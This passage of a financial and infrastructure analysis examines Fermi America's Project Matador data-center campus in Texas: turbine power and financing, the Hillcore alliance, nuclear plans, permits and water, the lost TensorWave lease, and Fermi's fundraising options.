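TensorWave's building needs about a ninth of the 2-gigawatt target. The six SGT-800s could supply it on their own if all were running, but Fermi has to plan for breakdowns and maintenance.

Gas turbines lose power in thin or hot air because less oxygen passes through them. A mid-range SGT-800 produces about 54 megawatts at sea level on a mild day. At Amarillo's elevation of 3,600 feet, that would fall to about 47 megawatts, and on a very hot afternoon it might fall to 40. The next table uses those two estimates and compares the total with the 222 megawatts the full building can draw.

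| Turbines available | Mild day | Hot day | Hot day with 86 MW from the grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All six | 282 MW | 240 MW | 326 MW |
| Five | 235 MW | 200 MW | 286 MW |
| Four | 188 MW | 160 MW | 246 MW |

With the first 86 megawatts from SPS, Fermi could therefore run the whole building on a hot day even if one turbine is out for maintenance and another fails. Without the grid, a single failure on a hot day would leave it 22 megawatts short. The margin would be a little smaller in practice because the power station uses some electricity itself.

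The three F-class turbines could provide more backup, but their size makes them poorly suited to a single building. One could carry nearly the whole load, so if it failed, Fermi would have to replace about 200 megawatts at once. Fermi could keep a second one running at low output, but that wastes fuel.

Batteries would supply power between a turbine's failure and the start of a spare. Replacing the output of a 47-megawatt turbine for 15 minutes takes about 12 megawatt-hours of storage. Batteries can also smooth out sudden changes in demand when thousands of AI chips start or stop together, which turbines handle less easily. Solar panels would save gas during the day but could not guarantee supply at night.

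Fermi doesn't need all this for the first handover. If it delivered a quarter of the building first, that part would draw at most 56 megawatts, which the first stage of the SPS supply could cover. Two SGT-800s would be enough to back up the grid, or three if Fermi also wanted a spare. When TensorWave starts paying rent may therefore depend more on the grid connection than on the turbines. The full building would still need gas power, because even the later 200 megawatts from SPS would fall 22 megawatts short.

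### Paying for the turbines and putting them in place

Three loans pay for most of the power equipment. Converge Digest lists a $500 million facility from the Japanese bank MUFG for turbines, $165 million from CSG Investments, and a $120 million loan for high-voltage equipment. The lender could increase the last loan by $100 million. Without that increase, the three loans total the $785 million of equipment financing that Fermi reported for the first quarter of 2026.

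These figures are borrowing limits, and Fermi had not borrowed the full amount. Its total debt at the end of June was $520 million. Borrowing the full $785 million at the 12.3 to 16.9 percent Fermi was paying on its equipment loans would cost $97 million to $133 million a year in interest, which is expensive for machines that aren't earning anything.

The turbine loans could also complicate the financing of TensorWave's building. The turbine lenders can seize the machines if Fermi defaults, but a bank lending for the building needs them to stay in place. The bank might ask Fermi to pay off the turbine lenders first, which would use up part of the new loan, or ask those lenders to agree not to remove the turbines while TensorWave is paying.

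Fermi expected the early groundwork and the first phase to cost more than $3 billion together, including about $2 billion in the 12 months after its annual report in March. To keep to the plan, it would have had to spend more than three times the $570 million it had invested in 2025, without any income from tenants.

On 30 June, Fermi announced that it had chosen Primoris Energy Services, a construction company, to build the balance of plant for the six SGT-800 turbines, meaning everything a power station needs apart from the turbines. Holland & Knight (2026), the law firm that advised Fermi, says this work includes underground utilities, equipment foundations and the connections between the generating units, which still had to be built before the turbines could run.

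Holland & Knight also wrote that the two companies would work toward a final contract for engineering, procurement and construction. The June agreement therefore probably let Primoris begin design and planning without committing it to a full price or completion date.

If the foundations, installation and testing took a year, Primoris would have had to start in earnest by September 2026 for the turbines to be ready when Fermi hoped to collect its first rent. AMD did not agree to support the project until October. Fermi could save time by finishing two or three turbines first and adding the others as TensorWave took over more of the building.

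The six turbines will start as a simple-cycle plant. Fermi plans to add one steam turbine later, making it a 6x1 combined-cycle plant. Before that addition, running the full building around the clock would take roughly 50 million cubic feet of gas a day. The steam turbine would cut the gas needed for the same electricity by about 30 percent. TensorWave pays for the fuel, so it would get most of that saving, while Fermi would gain extra capacity to sell to other tenants.

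### The Hillcore alliance

Fermi announced a much larger power agreement on 11 August, the same day as the TensorWave lease. Hillcore Energy Capital would build about 2.6 gigawatts of generating capacity at the campus, nearly all of it gas-fired. According to Willkie (2026), Hillcore's law firm, Hillcore Energy Capital is owned by Hillcore Group, a Canadian private investment firm with more than $6 billion under management, and the industrial contractor JV Driver Group.

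Hillcore and its partners would pay for the plants, own them and run them. Fermi would buy power only as it signed leases with tenants, on terms that matched each lease, and would pass on the cost of fuel. After ten years, Fermi could buy the plants at fair market value. The arrangement would spare Fermi the upfront cost and leave Hillcore with the risk of construction delays and breakdowns. But Fermi would give up part of the profit on electricity, and the plants could be expensive to buy if the campus did well.

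Hillcore's power would come too late for the first handover. The company aims to supply first power within 24 months of notice to proceed, the formal instruction to start work. Even if Fermi had given that notice when the alliance was announced in August 2026, the first 350 megawatts would have been due in August 2028, almost a year after Fermi hoped to collect its first rent.

The companies were also not yet ready to give notice. Their framework agreement left the definitive contracts and some approvals for later, and Hillcore would not start on the first plant until it had those contracts.

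The alliance could matter more for the two further buildings that TensorWave has an option to lease. Those buildings would need about 430 megawatts, somewhat more than Hillcore's first plant would produce. Fermi could make up the difference with its own spare turbines.

Fermi America said in *Fermi and Hillcore Energy Capital Announce 2.6 Gigawatt Power Strategic Alliance* (2026) that the deal would bring its available power to 4.8 gigawatts over about 30 months, or by February 2029. That looks optimistic. Even with an immediate start, if the first plant took the full 24 months, Hillcore would have to finish the other roughly 2.2 gigawatts in the next six.

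Money may be a greater obstacle to Hillcore's complex than time. At the $3 million to $4 million per megawatt that Fermi's finance chief quoted for power equipment, the complex would cost between $7.8 billion and $10.4 billion, more than all the assets Hillcore's investment parent manages. Hillcore's president, Russell Negus, called the project "immediately financeable", citing demand from Fermi's customers and the structure of the deal. But Fermi had only one tenant, and it planned to supply that tenant with power from other sources. Like Fermi's lenders, Hillcore's would have reason to wait for a customer with good credit.

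### The four reactors

The nuclear plan is even less relevant to TensorWave's first building. In June 2025, Fermi applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, for permission to build and run four Westinghouse AP1000s, which each produce about 1.1 gigawatts.

Fermi is seeking a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. Before the NRC issues one, its staff reviews the project's environmental effects and, separately, the safety of the reactors and the site. Neither a finished environmental review nor a favorable safety report allows Fermi to build a reactor. Fermi can clear and grade land without a license, but it needs the NRC's approval to lay the foundations of a reactor building. The agency can allow some foundation work before the full license through a limited work authorization, but Fermi would lose the money it spent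 on that work if the license never came.

Even with a combined license, Fermi could not load fuel into a completed reactor until the NRC found that the company had built it as the license requires. The license also would not provide financing or a buyer for the electricity.

Fermi first said it would start reactor construction in 2026 and have the first unit running by 2032. Data Center Map gives a date in the mid-2030s for the 11-gigawatt campus that included the four reactors. The time taken to build the only AP1000s in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, suggests further delay is likely. Their owners received a license in February 2012, and the first of the two reactors entered service in July 2023. If Fermi had a license in early 2027 and built at the same pace, its first reactor would start in 2038, about four years before TensorWave's lease ends.

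The two Vogtle reactors also cost more than $30 billion together. Four at that price would cost more than $60 billion, while Fermi has estimated the cost of the entire campus at $70 billion to $90 billion. Later reactors may be cheaper because builders have learned from Vogtle, but Fermi would need large savings to leave enough for the rest of the campus.

### Air permits and water

Fermi can't run its gas turbines without an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). The agency gave preliminary approval in November 2025 and issued the 6-gigawatt permit in February 2026. The permit is large enough for both Fermi's own planned turbines and Hillcore's plants, but Fermi might need to amend it if the final equipment or owner differs from the application.

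Zuberi (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Fermi America to File Additional 5GW Clean Air Permit in Texas*, that Fermi's March application for a clean air permit for another 5 gigawatts was part of the expansion to 17 gigawatts. Fermi wanted 11 gigawatts of gas power in total, with most of the rest coming from nuclear, solar and batteries. The first building doesn't depend on the second permit.

Texas air permits limit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and they generally lapse after 18 months unless the holder begins construction or gets an extension. The deadline for the February permit would be August 2027. Burning gas also releases carbon dioxide, although Fermi calls its gas power clean. Supplying the full TensorWave building from simple-cycle turbines would produce about one million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Six gigawatts of more efficient combined-cycle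 plants, running constantly, would produce roughly 20 million.

Water could limit the campus sooner than air quality. Amarillo has agreed to supply 2.5 million gallons a day, about as much as 8,000 American households use. Simple-cycle turbines need very little water, but data centers can use a lot for cooling. A common estimate for the industry is 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, the TensorWave building alone would use about 2 million gallons a day, or four fifths of the amount Amarillo has agreed to supply.

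The cooling systems Fermi plans for the building can recirculate water and use large fans to release the heat, which uses much less water but more electricity. To add many more buildings, Fermi would have to cool this way or find other water sources. An AP1000 reactor with ordinary cooling towers would evaporate about 18 million gallons a day, seven times what Amarillo has promised for the whole campus, so the reactors would also need a cooling system that uses less water.

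These amounts matter to people nearby because the Panhandle relies heavily on the Ogallala Aquifer, which farms and cities have been draining faster than rain refills it. Fermi pays Amarillo twice the local rate for water, which helps the city's budget and may fund new wells or pipes but doesn't refill the aquifer. A binding limit on each building's water use would better address residents' concerns.

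Residents also have reason to ask who pays for the power and what the county gets for its ten-year tax abatement. Generating most of its own electricity lets Fermi avoid some of the costs that a very large grid customer can impose on households. But it would still take up to 200 megawatts from SPS, and neighbors would have to live with the gas plants' emissions.

### The Texas freeze on data center approvals

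Similar complaints across the state led Governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted Texas as a center of AI development, to restrict data centers in 2026. In June, Abbott told the state's utility regulator and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to make data centers pay for the power infrastructure they need, and two stronger orders followed.

On 3 August, Abbott told the two bodies to pause approvals for data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT's grid while they audited the projects, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). TechSpot reported that projects that brought their own power were exempt because they did not need a connection.

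Matador appears to fall outside that order for a different reason. SPS belongs to the Southwest Power Pool, a separate grid that covers the Panhandle and parts of other states, and ERCOT doesn't approve connections there. Fermi could not rely entirely on the exemption for self-powered projects because it wants a grid connection.

The second order, on 21 September, was harder to avoid. Abbott told TCEQ to issue no permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board, the state's water planning agency, had finished their audits. He wrote in his letter that data centers "must pay their own way" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The audits covered electricity and water use, ownership, tax breaks and effects on local communities.

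TCEQ's authority covers the whole state, including places outside ERCOT's grid. The order also applied to permits for gas plants and diesel generators, so Fermi's plan to generate its own electricity did not exempt it. It was unclear how a project in the Panhandle could complete an audit run by a grid operator it did not use.

| Governor's order | What it paused | Likely effect on Matador |
|---|---|---|
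| 3 August 2026 | Approval of data centers connecting to ERCOT's grid | None, because SPS is on another grid |
| 21 September 2026 | New state environmental permits for data centers | No effect on the 6 GW air permit; possible delay to other permits |

Abbott stopped TCEQ from issuing new permits but did not cancel existing ones, so Fermi kept the air permit it had received in February. If its application for another 5 gigawatts was still pending in September, TCEQ could not approve it during the freeze. That would have delayed later phases without affecting the first building.

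Permits for construction runoff were a more immediate risk. Builders need them before they clear, grade or dig on a large site, and Foxhall (2026) reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* that the freeze covered them too. Fermi had been moving earth since 2025 and presumably already had a permit for that work. But a new contractor that takes control of a site in Texas usually has to register separately. If Fermi's builder for the TensorWave project had not done so by 21 September, it might have had to wait.

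The freeze was less complete in practice than in Abbott's letter. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen and FracTracker, which tracks energy projects, counted 35 permitting actions for data centers in the weeks after the order. Public Citizen's examples included at least six new runoff permits. A TCEQ spokesman replied that the agency had suspended those permits and was following the order. Developers therefore could not rely on approvals issued during the freeze.

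TCEQ told the governor on 19 October that it had paused permits for construction and infrastructure "directly supporting data centers". By 18 November it had resumed its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The freeze lasted about eight weeks. AMD agreed during the freeze to support Fermi, so any bank considering the construction loan would have had to check which permits Fermi held and which it still needed.

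Texas could adopt tougher rules. The head of the utility regulator asked lawmakers in July for more authority over data centers, and critics of Abbott's August order also wanted legislation. The Texas Legislature next meets in January 2027, when Fermi will need to be building to deliver on time. A new law could apply to projects outside ERCOT or those that generate their own power, although lawmakers often exempt projects that already have permits.

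## What happened after the agreement, late October to December 2026

Fermi and TensorWave parted in November 2026, less than six weeks after AMD agreed to support their lease. Nexithon Technologies reported the split on 21 November in its analysis of TensorWave's new contract with OpenAI, but said only that it had happened earlier that month. Without the lease, there is no rent for AMD to guarantee or for a bank to lend against.

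Nexithon Technologies mentions the split in one sentence and gives no reason for it. A split would explain why Cape Fear Advisors mentioned only a non-binding letter of intent in December. Neither account comes from the companies involved, but together they make it very likely that the August lease is over.

### McIntire's letter on financing

The lease had not fallen through by 21 October, when Fermi (2026) published a letter to shareholders from its chief executive, Lee McIntire, about how to finance the company's next stage. The letter came eight days after AMD's agreement and ten days before the lease's closing date. Fermi described McIntire's plan as "a disciplined capital strategy".

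Even with a $2 billion bank loan, Fermi would have needed another $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion for the first phase, minus what it had already spent on generating equipment.

Fermi might have had to find most of that sum before it could draw on the loan, while the building was still under construction and Fermi's share price was low. Existing shareholders would have borne the earliest risk and had their stakes heavily diluted.

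Fermi could have avoided some of the dilution by selling a stake in the project instead of issuing new shares. For example, an infrastructure fund might have paid $500 million for part of the subsidiary that owned the building. If the fund wanted a 12 percent annual return over the 15-year lease, it would need about $73 million a year. Fermi expected average rent of $433 million a year, and payments on a $2 billion loan at 7 percent would take about $220 million of that. The fund would receive about a third of what was left, before running costs. Fermi's shareholders would therefore give up much of the profit from their only leased building.

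### The missed closing and the construction loan

In September, Fermi and TensorWave set a 31 October deadline to close the lease. They either missed it or extended it by less than three weeks.

Fermi almost certainly did not get a construction loan for the building. The closing date was only 18 days after AMD's agreement, and banks usually take months to check the contracts, permits and engineering for a project of this size. The Texas freeze on environmental permits was also in force at the time. Even if a bank had signed a loan agreement, it would have had little reason to pay out money before the lease closed.

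Timing may have contributed to the split. TensorWave had promised OpenAI its first computing capacity in the first half of 2027, but Fermi did not plan to hand over any space until the second half, and it had not started on the building by August. Even that schedule became less believable as weeks passed without a loan.

Power may have been another concern. Converge Digest reported that six SGT-800 turbines, which Fermi was buying with a $165 million loan, would arrive in stages throughout 2028. If Fermi meant to use these turbines for TensorWave, its main gas plant would have come too late for a 2027 handover. Fermi had other turbines and a contract for grid power, so it might still have delivered power in time, but TensorWave would have been relying on a backup plan from a landlord that had never built a data center.

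TensorWave may also have found better space. AMD had already arranged space for its customers through Core Scientific, starting in 2027. There is no evidence that TensorWave is taking any of it, but the arrangement gave AMD at least one way to support TensorWave without waiting for Fermi to finance a new campus.

The split probably also ended TensorWave's option to rent two more buildings, since that option was part of the lease. AMD's separate agreement with Fermi about later phases may still formally exist. It would be of little use without another tenant that wanted AMD chips, and AMD would have to decide whether to support that tenant too.

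### Cash, debt and the cost of the first phase

Fermi had scheduled its third-quarter results call for 12 November (Fermi, 2026). The table gives a rough estimate of its financial position by then, based on its earlier accounts and the assumption that cash fell as quickly from July to September as it had in the previous three months.

| Fermi's estimated finances | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Cash at the end of June | $92 million |
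| Net proceeds of the July notes | $382 million |
| Assumed fall in cash, July to September | $150 million |
| Estimated cash at the end of September | $324 million |
| Debt at the end of June plus the July notes | $951 million |
| Estimated cost of TensorWave's building and power | $2.9–3.6 billion |

On this estimate, Fermi had enough cash to pay for about a tenth of the first phase, though $29 million of its June cash was restricted. The debt figure assumes that Fermi neither borrowed nor repaid anything else over the summer.

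Fermi could make its cash last longer by delaying construction, as it had in February, but it would still owe interest. The July notes cost about $22 million a year in interest. If the rest of its debt carried the same rates as its equipment loans, that would add $64 million to $88 million a year, for a total of roughly $86 million to $110 million. Fermi would have to pay this without collecting any rent, and it would eventually have to repay or refinance the loans.

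US accounting rules require a company to assess every quarter whether it can pay its debts over the following year, as Fermi had done in May. For the accounts it published on 12 November 2026, Fermi had to look ahead to November 2027. If it kept using cash at its second-quarter rate, it would run out in the spring.

Management can count a rescue plan in this assessment only if the company will probably carry it out and the plan will probably work. Fermi controls its construction spending, so it could reasonably count on cutting that, but it would have more trouble counting on new loans or share sales. The Yorkville loan, one of the sources it had relied on in May, was available only until October.

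### The report of Amazon's return

According to an unconfirmed report in mid-November, Amazon was returning to Project Matador, 11 months after it withdrew its offer to advance construction money. The report is not enough to conclude that Fermi has a new tenant.

The two companies were plausibly talking, since Fermi had said that negotiations continued after the 2025 withdrawal, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi Faces Market Turbulence as First Project Matador Tenant Steps Back*. The letter of intent that Cape Fear Advisors mentioned a year later could be a new one with Amazon, one with another company, or the original from September 2025.

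A binding lease with Amazon would be worth much more to Fermi than the one it lost. The 2025 proposal covered over four times the power of TensorWave's building and would have run five years longer. Amazon has a very strong credit rating, so lenders would not need AMD or anyone else to guarantee the rent. Under that proposal, Amazon would also have fitted out the buildings itself, lowering Fermi's cost per megawatt.

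AMD would have little reason to lend its credit to such a project, because Amazon doesn't need the help and designs its own AI chips.

Fermi cannot borrow much against a letter of intent. Amazon withdrew its construction money despite the first one, and even the TensorWave lease, which Fermi called binding, lasted only about three months. A lender would want a completed lease, with any closing conditions met, before counting Amazon's rent as income.

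### TensorWave's contract with OpenAI

On 16 November, TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the capacity will come from AMD's Instinct MI455X chips at several US sites that neither company named. The first capacity should come online in the first half of 2027, and TensorWave expects to finish by early 2028. OpenAI will be the only customer using the capacity.

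The companies did not disclose the contract's value.

None of this capacity should be attributed to Matador. Fermi could not have supplied the first part in time, and TensorWave had left the project by the time Nexithon Technologies analyzed the contract. The sizes do not match either. Nexithon says the 457 megawatts are IT power. If overhead took a fifth of the total, TensorWave would need about 571 megawatts of facility power. The first Matador building would have provided about 178 megawatts of IT power, less than two fifths of what OpenAI ordered.

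The contract should still make TensorWave a stronger tenant for whichever landlords it uses. Before November, it had named mainly young AI companies as customers. It now has one very large customer committed for six years, slightly longer than the usual five.

Even so, the contract would not have removed the need for a guarantor at Matador. If OpenAI had used the whole building for the first six years and its payments to TensorWave had covered the rent, Fermi would have collected about $2.6 billion, with $3.9 billion still due over the remaining nine years. To pay the remainder, TensorWave would have needed another customer or a renewal from OpenAI.

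The bank would also have had most of its money at risk, because Fermi would still have owed about $1.43 billion after six years of equal annual payments on a 15-year, $2 billion loan at 7 percent. The table shows how much Fermi could have borrowed if a bank had counted only the rent from the OpenAI period. It uses the same simplified assumptions about rent, running costs and debt coverage as the earlier loan estimates.

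| Income the bank counts | Annual debt payments | Largest loan at 7 percent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six years of rent backed by OpenAI | $333 million | $1.6 billion |
| Fifteen years of rent backed by AMD | $333 million | $3.0 billion |

The smaller loan would have covered only about half the project's cost. A bank might also have questioned OpenAI's ability to pay, since Nvidia had to guarantee OpenAI's obligations for its Ohio site. AMD's support could have provided up to nine more years of reliable income.

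The contract also requires TensorWave to spend heavily before OpenAI's payments become substantial. TensorWave has to buy the chips, lease or build the sites and pay for the power, according to Nexithon Technologies. At the prices implied by AMD's deals with Meta and OpenAI, chips for 457 megawatts would cost between $4.6 billion and $7.6 billion, or 13 to 22 times the $350 million TensorWave raised in June. Lenders will probably provide most of that money, and they will want OpenAI's payments to repay the chip loans first.

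TensorWave must also grow very quickly. It had 35 megawatts running and 225 employees in November, and plans to have more than 1,000 employees by the end of 2027. Nexithon Technologies could identify only one agreement with an outside data center company, TecFusions, for 20 megawatts in Pennsylvania and Arizona. TensorWave says it has secured more than two gigawatts, so it may have other sites it has not named. If it doesn't, it will have to replace a large amount of capacity in little more than a year after losing Matador.

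The contract gives AMD a large chip sale without the expense of guaranteeing Fermi's building. Dina places the deal within AMD's existing partnership with OpenAI. Nexithon Technologies is more cautious and notes that the companies have not said whether the 457 megawatts count toward OpenAI's six-gigawatt total. If they do, they would make up almost half of the first gigawatt, which OpenAI has already committed to buy. TensorWave's contract would then help fill an existing order rather than add to demand for AMD's chips.

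### Raising money as AI shares fell

Fermi lost its tenant while investors were selling AI shares. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Fermi's shares fell 34 percent, from $3.16 on 14 October to $2.10 on 23 November. At their lowest, $1.53, they were worth less than half their mid-October price.

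The general decline could explain much of the fall to $2.10, but the drop to $1.53 suggests investors were also worried about Fermi itself. The end of the TensorWave lease is an obvious reason. The later recovery may reflect hopes of a deal with Amazon.

Selling shares in August would have diluted existing shareholders far less. Fermi's stock reached $7.39 on the day it announced the TensorWave lease, according to 金融界's *美股异动丨Fermi大涨超25%，斩获65亿美元AI数据中心租约* (2026), a Chinese market report. The next table shows what it would take to raise $900 million, the low end of what Fermi would have needed on top of a $2 billion loan. It assumes about 633 million existing shares and no discount for the new buyers.

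| Share price | New shares needed | New buyers' stake in Fermi |
|---|---:|---:|
| $7.39, high on 11 August | 122 million | 16% |
| $3.16, on 14 October | 285 million | 31% |
| $2.10, on 23 November | 429 million | 40% |
| $1.53, low in the four weeks to 23 November | 588 million | 48% |

Fermi would probably have to issue more shares than this, because a sale that large would push the price down further. At $1.53 a share, the company was worth about $970 million, so it would have been trying to raise almost its entire market value.

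Another sale of convertible notes would also be difficult. In July, Fermi (2026) proposed selling $350 million of notes and, because demand was strong, sold $431 million. By 23 November, the shares would have had to more than quadruple to reach the $9.52 exchange price that attracted those buyers.

If Fermi sold the same amount of notes with an exchange price 30 percent above its November share price, the exchange price would be about $2.73. Holders could exchange the notes for 158 million shares, compared with 45 million under the July terms. They would probably also demand a higher interest rate, now that Fermi had more debt and no confirmed lease.

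Selling its turbines may be Fermi's most practical way to raise cash, since they keep their resale value without TensorWave. Fermi would first have to repay the lenders that hold claims on the machines, but it would also save the interest on those loans. A sale could make it harder to attract a new tenant, because ready access to power is one of Fermi's main attractions and replacement turbines could take years to arrive.
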